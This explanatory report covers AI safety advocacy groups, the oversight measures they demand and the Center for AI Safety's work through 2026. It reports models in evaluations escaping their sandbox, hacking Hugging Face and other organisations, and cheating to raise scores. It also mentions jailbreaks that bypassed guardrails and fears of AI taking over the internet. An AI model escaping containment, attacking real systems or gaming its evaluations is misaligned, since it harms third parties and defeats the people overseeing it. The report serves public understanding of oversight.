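# AI safety advocacy groups and their efforts to bring AI developers under oversight

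## What are AI safety advocacy groups, and why do they want developers overseen?

AI safety advocacy groups are non-profits, campaigns and student associations that want outside oversight of the companies building the most capable AI systems. They are part of civil society, the organised groups outside government and business, such as charities and unions. Their main concern is catastrophic risk, which means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some of the groups exist because of concern about the most extreme case, human extinction.

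AI safety advocacy groups watch developers, the companies that train their own AI models, rather than the far larger number of firms that build products on other companies' models. Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Oversight means any arrangement that lets someone outside a developer inspect, limit or penalise what it does. It ranges from an auditor who reads a company's test results to a government office that can forbid a release, and the groups disagree about how far the law should go.

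### The argument for oversight

The argument for oversight starts with incentives. A developer that releases a stronger model before its rivals wins customers and investors. If the model then does damage, part of the harm falls on people who never bought it and had no say in how carefully the company tested it. Economists call this an externality. In the textbook account, a company that keeps the gains from an activity but bears only part of its costs will do too much of it, or do it too fast. Liability law partly corrects this by giving companies that expect to pay for damage a reason to prevent it. But no company can pay for a catastrophe, and once the damages exceed everything it owns, a bigger disaster costs it nothing more.

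Secrecy makes this worse because customers can't leave a careless company, and victims can't sue it, unless they know what happened. People outside a developer see its training runs, internal tests and unreleased models when the developer chooses to show them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His account supports the claim that developers face this pressure, but it doesn't show how far they have given in to it.

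Developers reply that they have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company that caused it, and that their engineers know the models better than an inspector would. Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible developer, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes its recent promise to put safety before speed where the two conflict. The Trump administration worries instead that Chinese companies will win the AI race. Much of the dispute is about which risks a company's self-interest will lead it to address, and whether an outside body could competently judge the others. An inspector who understands the models less well than the engineers do may cause delays without making the models much safer.

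### Kinds of group

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the wider argument over AI as one among many voices rather than two neat camps. The safety groups are also varied, and they are easiest to sort by the work they do.

Research and advocacy centres produce studies and use them to argue for policy. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does technical research and runs a computing cluster for other safety researchers. In 2023 it published a statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Lobbying groups try to persuade lawmakers and their staff. The AI Policy Network, for example, presses for federal policies to prepare the United States for AI that matches human thinking. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project compare developers' safety promises with what they do, and publicise the gaps.

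PauseAI, a protest movement, wants a halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems until someone knows how to build them safely, and its members demonstrate outside company offices and international summits. Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, mostly do field-building, which means recruiting, teaching and equipping people who may later work on AI safety. Election committees spend money on campaigns. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up the Public First network in 2025 to back candidates of either party who favour safeguards on AI.

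Most of the larger organisations do more than one kind of work. The Future of Life Institute funds research, organises open letters, and lobbies officials in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. They campaign much less, but campaigners rely heavily on their findings.

### Legal forms in the United States

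Many of these groups are American, and US tax and election law governs what each may do with its money. The numbers in the table refer to a section of the federal tax code.

| Form | Gifts | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3), a charity | Donors may deduct them from taxable income | Only a little | No support for or opposition to candidates |
| 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation | Not deductible | No limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Permitted, if it is not the main activity |
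| Super PAC, a political committee | Not deductible, no limit on size | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them |

Charities face a low limit on lobbying. Under a spending test that they may opt into, they can spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying and smaller shares of anything above that, up to $1 million a year. An organisation that wants both tax-deductible donations and more freedom to lobby therefore sets up two bodies with separate accounts. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a 501(c)(3), and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4). The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill.

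A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, while a 501(c)(4) can usually keep its donors' names from the public. When a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the organisation but often not its donors.

### Growth since 2014

Five people, including the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million the next year to start its research programme. At that stage the institute mainly made grants and held conferences. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later its supporters demonstrated in thirteen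 countries.

As AI safety advocacy groups expanded in 2025 and 2026, they gained election money and allies from well outside technology. The Future of Life Institute organised a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" in March 2026, whose backers included a national teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a left-wing Democratic group. More than a million people had signed it by September.

### The events of 2026

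On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a set of its own models.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved programs. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to enter other OpenAI systems, and from there reached the open internet. Hugging Face seemed to them a likely place to find material about the test, so they hacked the company and used what they took to raise their scores. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company does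 not by default monitor the system it uses for such evaluations.

Many headlines said the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what its makers asked and had cheated to do it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former nuclear safety auditor now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Booth that an environment that can connect to a download service is not sealed, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Her criticism is some evidence that outsiders can see weaknesses that a developer's own engineers have let pass.

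OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model had gained access to real systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The systems belonged to three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it was using, machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. The prompt told the models that everything around them was a simulation. One model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while the newest of the three models involved stopped once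 it reached that conclusion.

ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) presented these cases as escapes. Anthropic denies that any model deliberately tried to escape, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their makers intend. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, which Muncaster covered in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

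Anthropic's milder reading does little to weaken the case for oversight, because safety inspectors in other industries routinely deal with faulty set-ups and unread logs. The dates are more awkward for the company than the diagnosis. The earliest intrusions go back to April, Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. In Anthropic's favor, it published the results within a week of starting its review, and no regulator had told it to look. Both companies also chose to invite outside reviewers. OpenAI (2026) named METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, and Anthropic was in talks with METR.

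Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, which removes one motive for promoting the company's technology, though Axios notes that he still held equity in OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's personal estimate of the odds of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, though nobody has a tested method for estimating such odds.

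The posts drew more than 115 million views. More senior people had made similar warnings to far smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post reached 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference largely to timing. By September most Americans already opposed data centres near their homes and 77% worried about electricity bills, so the public was receptive to a warning about AI companies. Lichtenberg also points to research on "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible just because people keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

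Even so, within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". On 19 November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as reasons. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among its 26 founders, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The advocacy groups did not cause the breaches or the resignation, so they were not solely responsible for the political mood of late 2026.

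### Oversight as it stood in December 2026

Congress has set no binding safety standard for frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face breach fell below those thresholds, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under them "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Booth also found no law on the security of models that a developer uses only internally, and the July breach began with such models.

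The federal executive branch has acted without new legislation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The government can evidently stop a release when it wants to, but it has not published a standard that developers or the public could use to tell when it will.

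Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). Few other governments have similar powers. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, using data up to September 2025, and found independent oversight bodies in 28. The AI Act accounted for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections countries had added since the index's previous edition.

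The EU's powers over frontier developers are still largely untested. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

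## What do these groups demand, and where do they disagree?

The groups' demands range from requiring developers to publish what they do to banning superintelligence outright. Many groups back several of these demands and treat the milder ones as steps towards the stricter ones.

### Transparency laws

Transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, make developers publish safety plans or report incidents but don't set a required level of safety. Encode AI, a student-founded advocacy group, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state legislation, co-sponsored the California law. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states already require frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, along with "system cards" on what each model can do and what could go wrong with it. Anthropic would also require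 regular reports on each developer's overall level of risk.

Such laws are fairly easy to write, because legislators don't have to decide how safe a model should be. They also give watchdogs a published promise to check. But a developer can comply by publishing a poor plan and following it. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* notes that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that transparency alone is not enough.

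### Independent audits

An independent audit is an examination of a developer's models or practices by people the developer does not control. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make such audits compulsory. Every frontier developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests some models by voluntary agreement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* rates the audit section as the bill's best, but reports that safety advocates disagree about whether the bill as a whole is good enough.

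Anthropic was slow to notice its own models' break-ins, which supports the case for audits. The usual objection is that an auditor paid by the developer may go easy on it to be hired again, much as credit-rating agencies did with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. Requiring auditors to hold a licence that the government can withdraw is a partial remedy. Another problem is that, without a government standard, auditors can often check only whether a company follows its own rules.

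### Binding standards and the Senate letter

A binding standard is a safety requirement that government sets and enforces with penalties. On 16 September 2026, about a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a coalition wrote to the leaders of both parties in the US Senate to ask for such standards. ARI (2026), or Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, published the letter. Its signatories made three demands:

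- The government, rather than AI companies, should set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and enforce them.
- Independent examiners should evaluate both the models and the way companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states can impose stricter rules.

Twenty organisations and five individuals signed. Some specialised in AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Others came from far outside the field: Consumer Reports, which tests household products; Common Cause, which campaigns on voting and corruption; and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and children. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also signed. MIRI wants a worldwide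 halt, but Bourgon could sign because the signatories described their demands as a minimum.

The letter's lack of detail probably helped. It sets no threshold for which models count as advanced, no penalty, and no test for models to pass. Groups that agree on the principle may disagree over the standard once someone drafts it.

The demand for a federal floor responds to the threat of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future, a political network with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, wants one federal law to replace the states' rules, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Companies would then face a single set of requirements instead of as many as fifty. Anthropic proposes to override state law only on the safety functions that a federal law covers, leaving states free to act on matters such as child safety.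 But SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the main state laws on catastrophic risk, cover those same functions, so even this narrower version could displace them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged a draft bill leaked from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have overridden.

Some advocates would rather wait than accept a weak federal law. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim argues that safety groups don't need to compromise because voters already want regulation. The midterm elections strengthened that argument. After the Democrats' large victory, Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

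The main attraction of binding standards is that they apply to every competitor at once, so a careful company doesn't lose customers by being careful. The main difficulty is knowing what to require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, points out that regulators are no better than anyone else at aligning advanced AI with human values. Others worry that bad rules would slow useful work for little gain in safety. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people around her worry too much about this, arguing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of over-regulation are tiny beside those of under-regulation. Her argument holds if catastrophe is reasonably likely, which many opponents of regulation deny.

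### A conditional pause

Under a conditional pause, developers stop some of their work when a specified warning sign appears and resume when a specified condition has been met. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a version for frontier developers:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development.
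3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop related work.
4. They analyse the danger and add safeguards.
5. They resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a shared auditor, or law.

PauseAI wants the halt to come first, which puts the burden of proof on developers. It does not oppose AI as such, and objected when Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* originally labelled it "anti-AI". Slowing down also has support inside the companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported on a July letter about the automation of AI development from 1,134 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei.

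A conditional pause is easier to accept than an immediate halt because it disrupts development little if the danger never appears. But it relies on tests that may miss a dangerous ability, and a company that has to stop when its model fails has a reason to prefer easy tests. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

Some campaigners want governments to set limits in advance. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which demanded that governments reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on lines that no AI developer may cross. Governments had not done so by early December.

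### A ban on superintelligence

MIRI and ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States, want governments to prohibit superintelligence, at least until it can be built safely. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for this. Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for a ban, and for a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

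*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's reasoning in four steps. First, AI progress will not stop at the human level. Second, a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals. Third, current methods are very likely to give it the wrong goals, because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. Fourth, a system that is more capable than people and pursues the wrong goals would probably kill everyone.

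Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that shows what a ban would mean for a developer. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission and would train under monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so repeating its training would be illegal. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let a developer do more with the same number of operations. People could still use existing models.

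Scher and colleagues argue that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give. They acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would surrender its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments. Their case depends heavily on the claim that developers will not solve alignment in time, which they support with general reasons but do not fully defend. Someone who rejects that claim has much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

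Critics also call a halt politically impossible. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* responds that California's SB 1047 was fairly mild, yet the governor still vetoed it in 2024. That example shows that moderation doesn't guarantee success, but California passed the still milder SB 53 a year later, which suggests that asking for less does sometimes help.

### Amodei's plan to pace development

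In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026), the head of one of the companies the campaigners were trying to restrain, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that development had to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. The other was that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable group of models with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

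His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest to reach, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be among the hardest.

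With "pacing", Amodei asks companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so, but he does not ask them to stop training. Campaigners who want a halt could therefore welcome his account of the danger and still find his proposal too weak.

The signatories of the Senate letter called the companies' new voluntary commitments "a step forward" but noted that the companies decide how far those commitments reach. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) was harsher. Evan Greer, the digital rights group's director, said, "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but she accepted that the technology was dangerous and called for strict regulation. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that entrench the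 largest companies or undermine open-source models.

There were grounds for suspicion, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and the midterm elections were weeks away. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites experts who said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years. It also gives money to political groups that favour regulation, which critics can read as sincerity or self-interest.

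The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Center for AI Safety released a statement attacking the company's risk-taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it. That month, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The principles were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

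Amodei's motives matter less for the first step of his plan than for the rest, because outsiders will be able to see whether the evaluators arrive and whether they publish anything the company dislikes. But Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, which is a good reason to put the same duty into law.

### Stop, or stay ahead?

People who share the fear of extinction also disagree about whether a company like Anthropic should be building frontier models at all. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described two strategies: persuading developers to stop advancing what their models can do, and making sure that the developers considered most responsible are in the lead.

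The essayist Scott Alexander had started that round of argument with a post against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Its supporters want companies to stop even if their rivals carry on, and worried employees to resign and warn the public. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second, which he repeated in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

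In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) similarly argues that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford much monitoring or delay, because both cost money. He adds that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

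Opponents of this strategy doubt that a developer can race responsibly. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees little practical difference between Alexander's fallback and an open bid for dominance. He argues that in both, people who believe they are the good side hurry to build the dangerous thing first, though he rates his confidence as only medium. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He adds that the practical differences are smaller than they look, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

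AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that a company could stop training more capable models for a limited time, move its staff to safety research and products, and start again if nobody followed. This would limit what the company stood to lose. The company also wouldn't have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, as it would if it had promised to stop only if others did.

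The argument depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it is also a problem for the other strategy, because a responsible developer with a six-month lead would have only about that long to make its most dangerous model safe. It is also uncertain whether the developer would use the time that way. OpenAI told the Associated Press in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, so leaders do sometimes hold back, but it was also heading for a stock-market listing and had reasons to look cautious.

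An advocacy group's goal affects whom it works with. A group that wants the best developer to win may help Anthropic write laws and send it talented recruits, while one that wants every developer to stop will treat Anthropic as a target. In the discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, an earlier attempt to separate the two camps, one contributor argued that they had never really been allies.

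### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers in AI ethics, a field concerned with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers, object to both camps' focus on extinction. In a 2023 statement answering the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of imagined "digital minds" distracts from how companies already exploit workers, take data without permission, spread synthetic media and concentrate power. They also argued that talk of all-powerful AI flatters the companies selling it, and that blaming the machine lets its makers escape responsibility. They too wanted regulation, including a duty to disclose training data.

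Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the charge after the chief executives' warnings in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that the debate was "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", and pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The AP's report listed the summer's hacking incidents among the subjects that get less attention because of talk of extinction. Safety groups cite the same incidents as evidence for their fears, so the line between present and future harms is less clear than it was in 2023.

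Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and were then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

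This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence on the version that matters most to critics, which concerns institutions. Someone answering a survey can worry about everything at once, but a Senate committee has limited time, a newspaper has limited space and a foundation has a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi did not study any of these, and reactions to a few headlines can't show the effect of years of repeated warnings.

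The Senate letter provides some evidence for each side. Consumer and children's groups signed it, which would be surprising if concern about catastrophe simply drove out other causes. But the three demands the signatories called essential all concern advanced AI, and they listed extra protection for children who use chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention.

Some safety advocates have worried about the opposite, that everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that these concerns could instead bring people to the subject. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, said that people who care most about immediate problems may still believe in the larger danger.

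## What does the Center for AI Safety do?

The Center for AI Safety does its own research, helps other people do theirs, and campaigns for safety rules. It has combined research and advocacy for most of its short history, so its record gives some idea of whether research makes a campaign more credible and how much campaigning harms the research.

### Leadership and money

Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety and still runs it as executive director, has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. In June 2026 the centre created the post of president for Devin Kim, an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At xAI, Kim had led work on tools for post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a trained model behaves. The centre's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) says he is in charge of research, strategy and relations with policymakers.

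More managers from industry followed within weeks. The Center for AI Safety (2026) hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former head of communications at the share-trading app Robinhood, to take its research to people outside the technical community. Phil Lau, formerly of Google, joined to run operations. The Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a job paying $220,000 to $345,000, divides the organisation into six areas: research, publications, public engagement, operations, special projects and "federal".

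The centre took in $6.66 million in 2022, its first year, according to tax return figures in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts revenue for the 2024 filing year at $10.2 million and assets at $12.6 million. It also lists total expenses as zero, which must be a mistake, since it lists pay of $321,000 for the executive director alone. If the centre spends roughly what it takes in, those assets would fund it for about a year without new gifts. The 2026 expansion will not appear in a tax return until 2027 at the earliest.

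### Research and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that anyone can use to score an AI model. Benchmarks give a small non-profit a cheap way to influence large developers, because once a benchmark is widely used, developers run it on each new model and publish the result.

In 2024 the centre's researchers published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or computer attack. A high score may mean that a model has dangerous knowledge. Developers who try to remove that knowledge can use the same questions to check whether they succeeded. HarmBench, from the same year, is a common way for researchers to test automated attacks meant to make a model misbehave. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year, the American and British AI safety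 institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This is the centre's own account, though the two government institutes could easily contradict it if it were wrong.

The centre's best-known benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, which it made with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers. Specialists in many fields sent in the hardest questions they could devise that had a definite answer, and the organisers kept questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. More than 1,200 people had contributed by the end of 2024. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

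Those two numbers make the speed of AI progress easy to explain to a senator or a newspaper reader, which is much of the exam's value in public debate. The starting score was low partly because the organisers had thrown out questions the models could already answer. The exam tests only whether a model can answer closed questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and a model that fails could still break into other companies' computers.

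Outsiders use the exam. Anthropic quotes its models' scores when it launches them, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a refined 1,000-question version in October 2026, where it scored 68%. This success is slightly awkward for a safety group, because developers that advertise their scores are advertising how capable their models are. In 2024 the centre justified the exam by arguing that oversight requires a way to track models as they approach expert level.

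In *Research Projects*, the Center for AI Safety undertakes not to pursue work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general, a rule meant to keep its research from speeding up AI. *Safetywashing*, one of its 2024 papers, found that scores on most benchmarks, including many that are claimed to measure safety, correlate closely with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A developer could therefore report progress on "safety" just by building a bigger model.

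The center's research also produces safety methods, such as "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it begins to generate dangerous output. In a contest with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes, attackers needed about 20,000 attempts to get past them. This is strong protection against a person typing prompts by hand, but weaker against a program that can make 20,000 attempts automatically.

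The papers listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* have since become more varied. The Remote Labor Index, from October 2025, measures how much remote work AI can automate. CheatBench, from September 2026, measures "reward gaming", in which an AI agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. OpenAI's models had done something similar in the Hugging Face breach two months earlier.

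An April 2026 paper by Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues is much less closely related to the oversight of developers. It examines whether language models that talk as if they feel pleasure or pain are merely imitating people. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview*, the researchers measured in several independent ways what a model treats as good or bad for itself, and found that the measures agree more closely in larger models. Models tried to end bad experiences when they could. Insults lowered their measured wellbeing, and kindness and creative work raised it. The researchers do not conclude that the models are conscious.

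The European Commission recently appointed Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, to the Scientific Panel for its AI Act, according to the centre's *CAIS Newsroom*. This is better evidence of the centre's influence than any count of papers, because an outside body with power over AI companies chose him for his expertise, though one seat on the panel does not decide what the Commission does.

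### The compute cluster

Experiments on large models need specialised processors that few university departments can afford. The Center for AI Safety gives safety researchers free use of a cluster of these processors. By the time of the centre's 2024 review, about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations. A more recent job advertisement from the centre, *Director, Operations*, reports over 16,000 citations.

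The Center for AI Safety lists professors at Stanford, Tübingen and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology among those involved. It also points to a project, covered by *The New York Times*, that found an automatic way to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems, which then gave instructions for things like building a bomb. This is the cluster's most useful work for oversight, because people outside the developers showed that a protection the developers relied on did not hold.

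The totals come from the centre itself, but it lists the papers on Google Scholar, where anyone can check them. The papers don't show how much difference the cluster made, because some of these researchers would have found processors elsewhere or run smaller experiments without it. Citations show only that other researchers noticed a paper, not that a developer changed anything because of it.

### Courses, a textbook and a newsletter

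In December 2024, Taylor & Francis published Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which is for readers who don't work in machine learning. An online course based on it had 240 participants that year, and the centre now advertises the course as training more than 1,000 "future AI safety leaders". The centre also offers an introductory course with the online teaching company Coursera, and a three-month fellowship for research on how institutions should respond to advanced AI.

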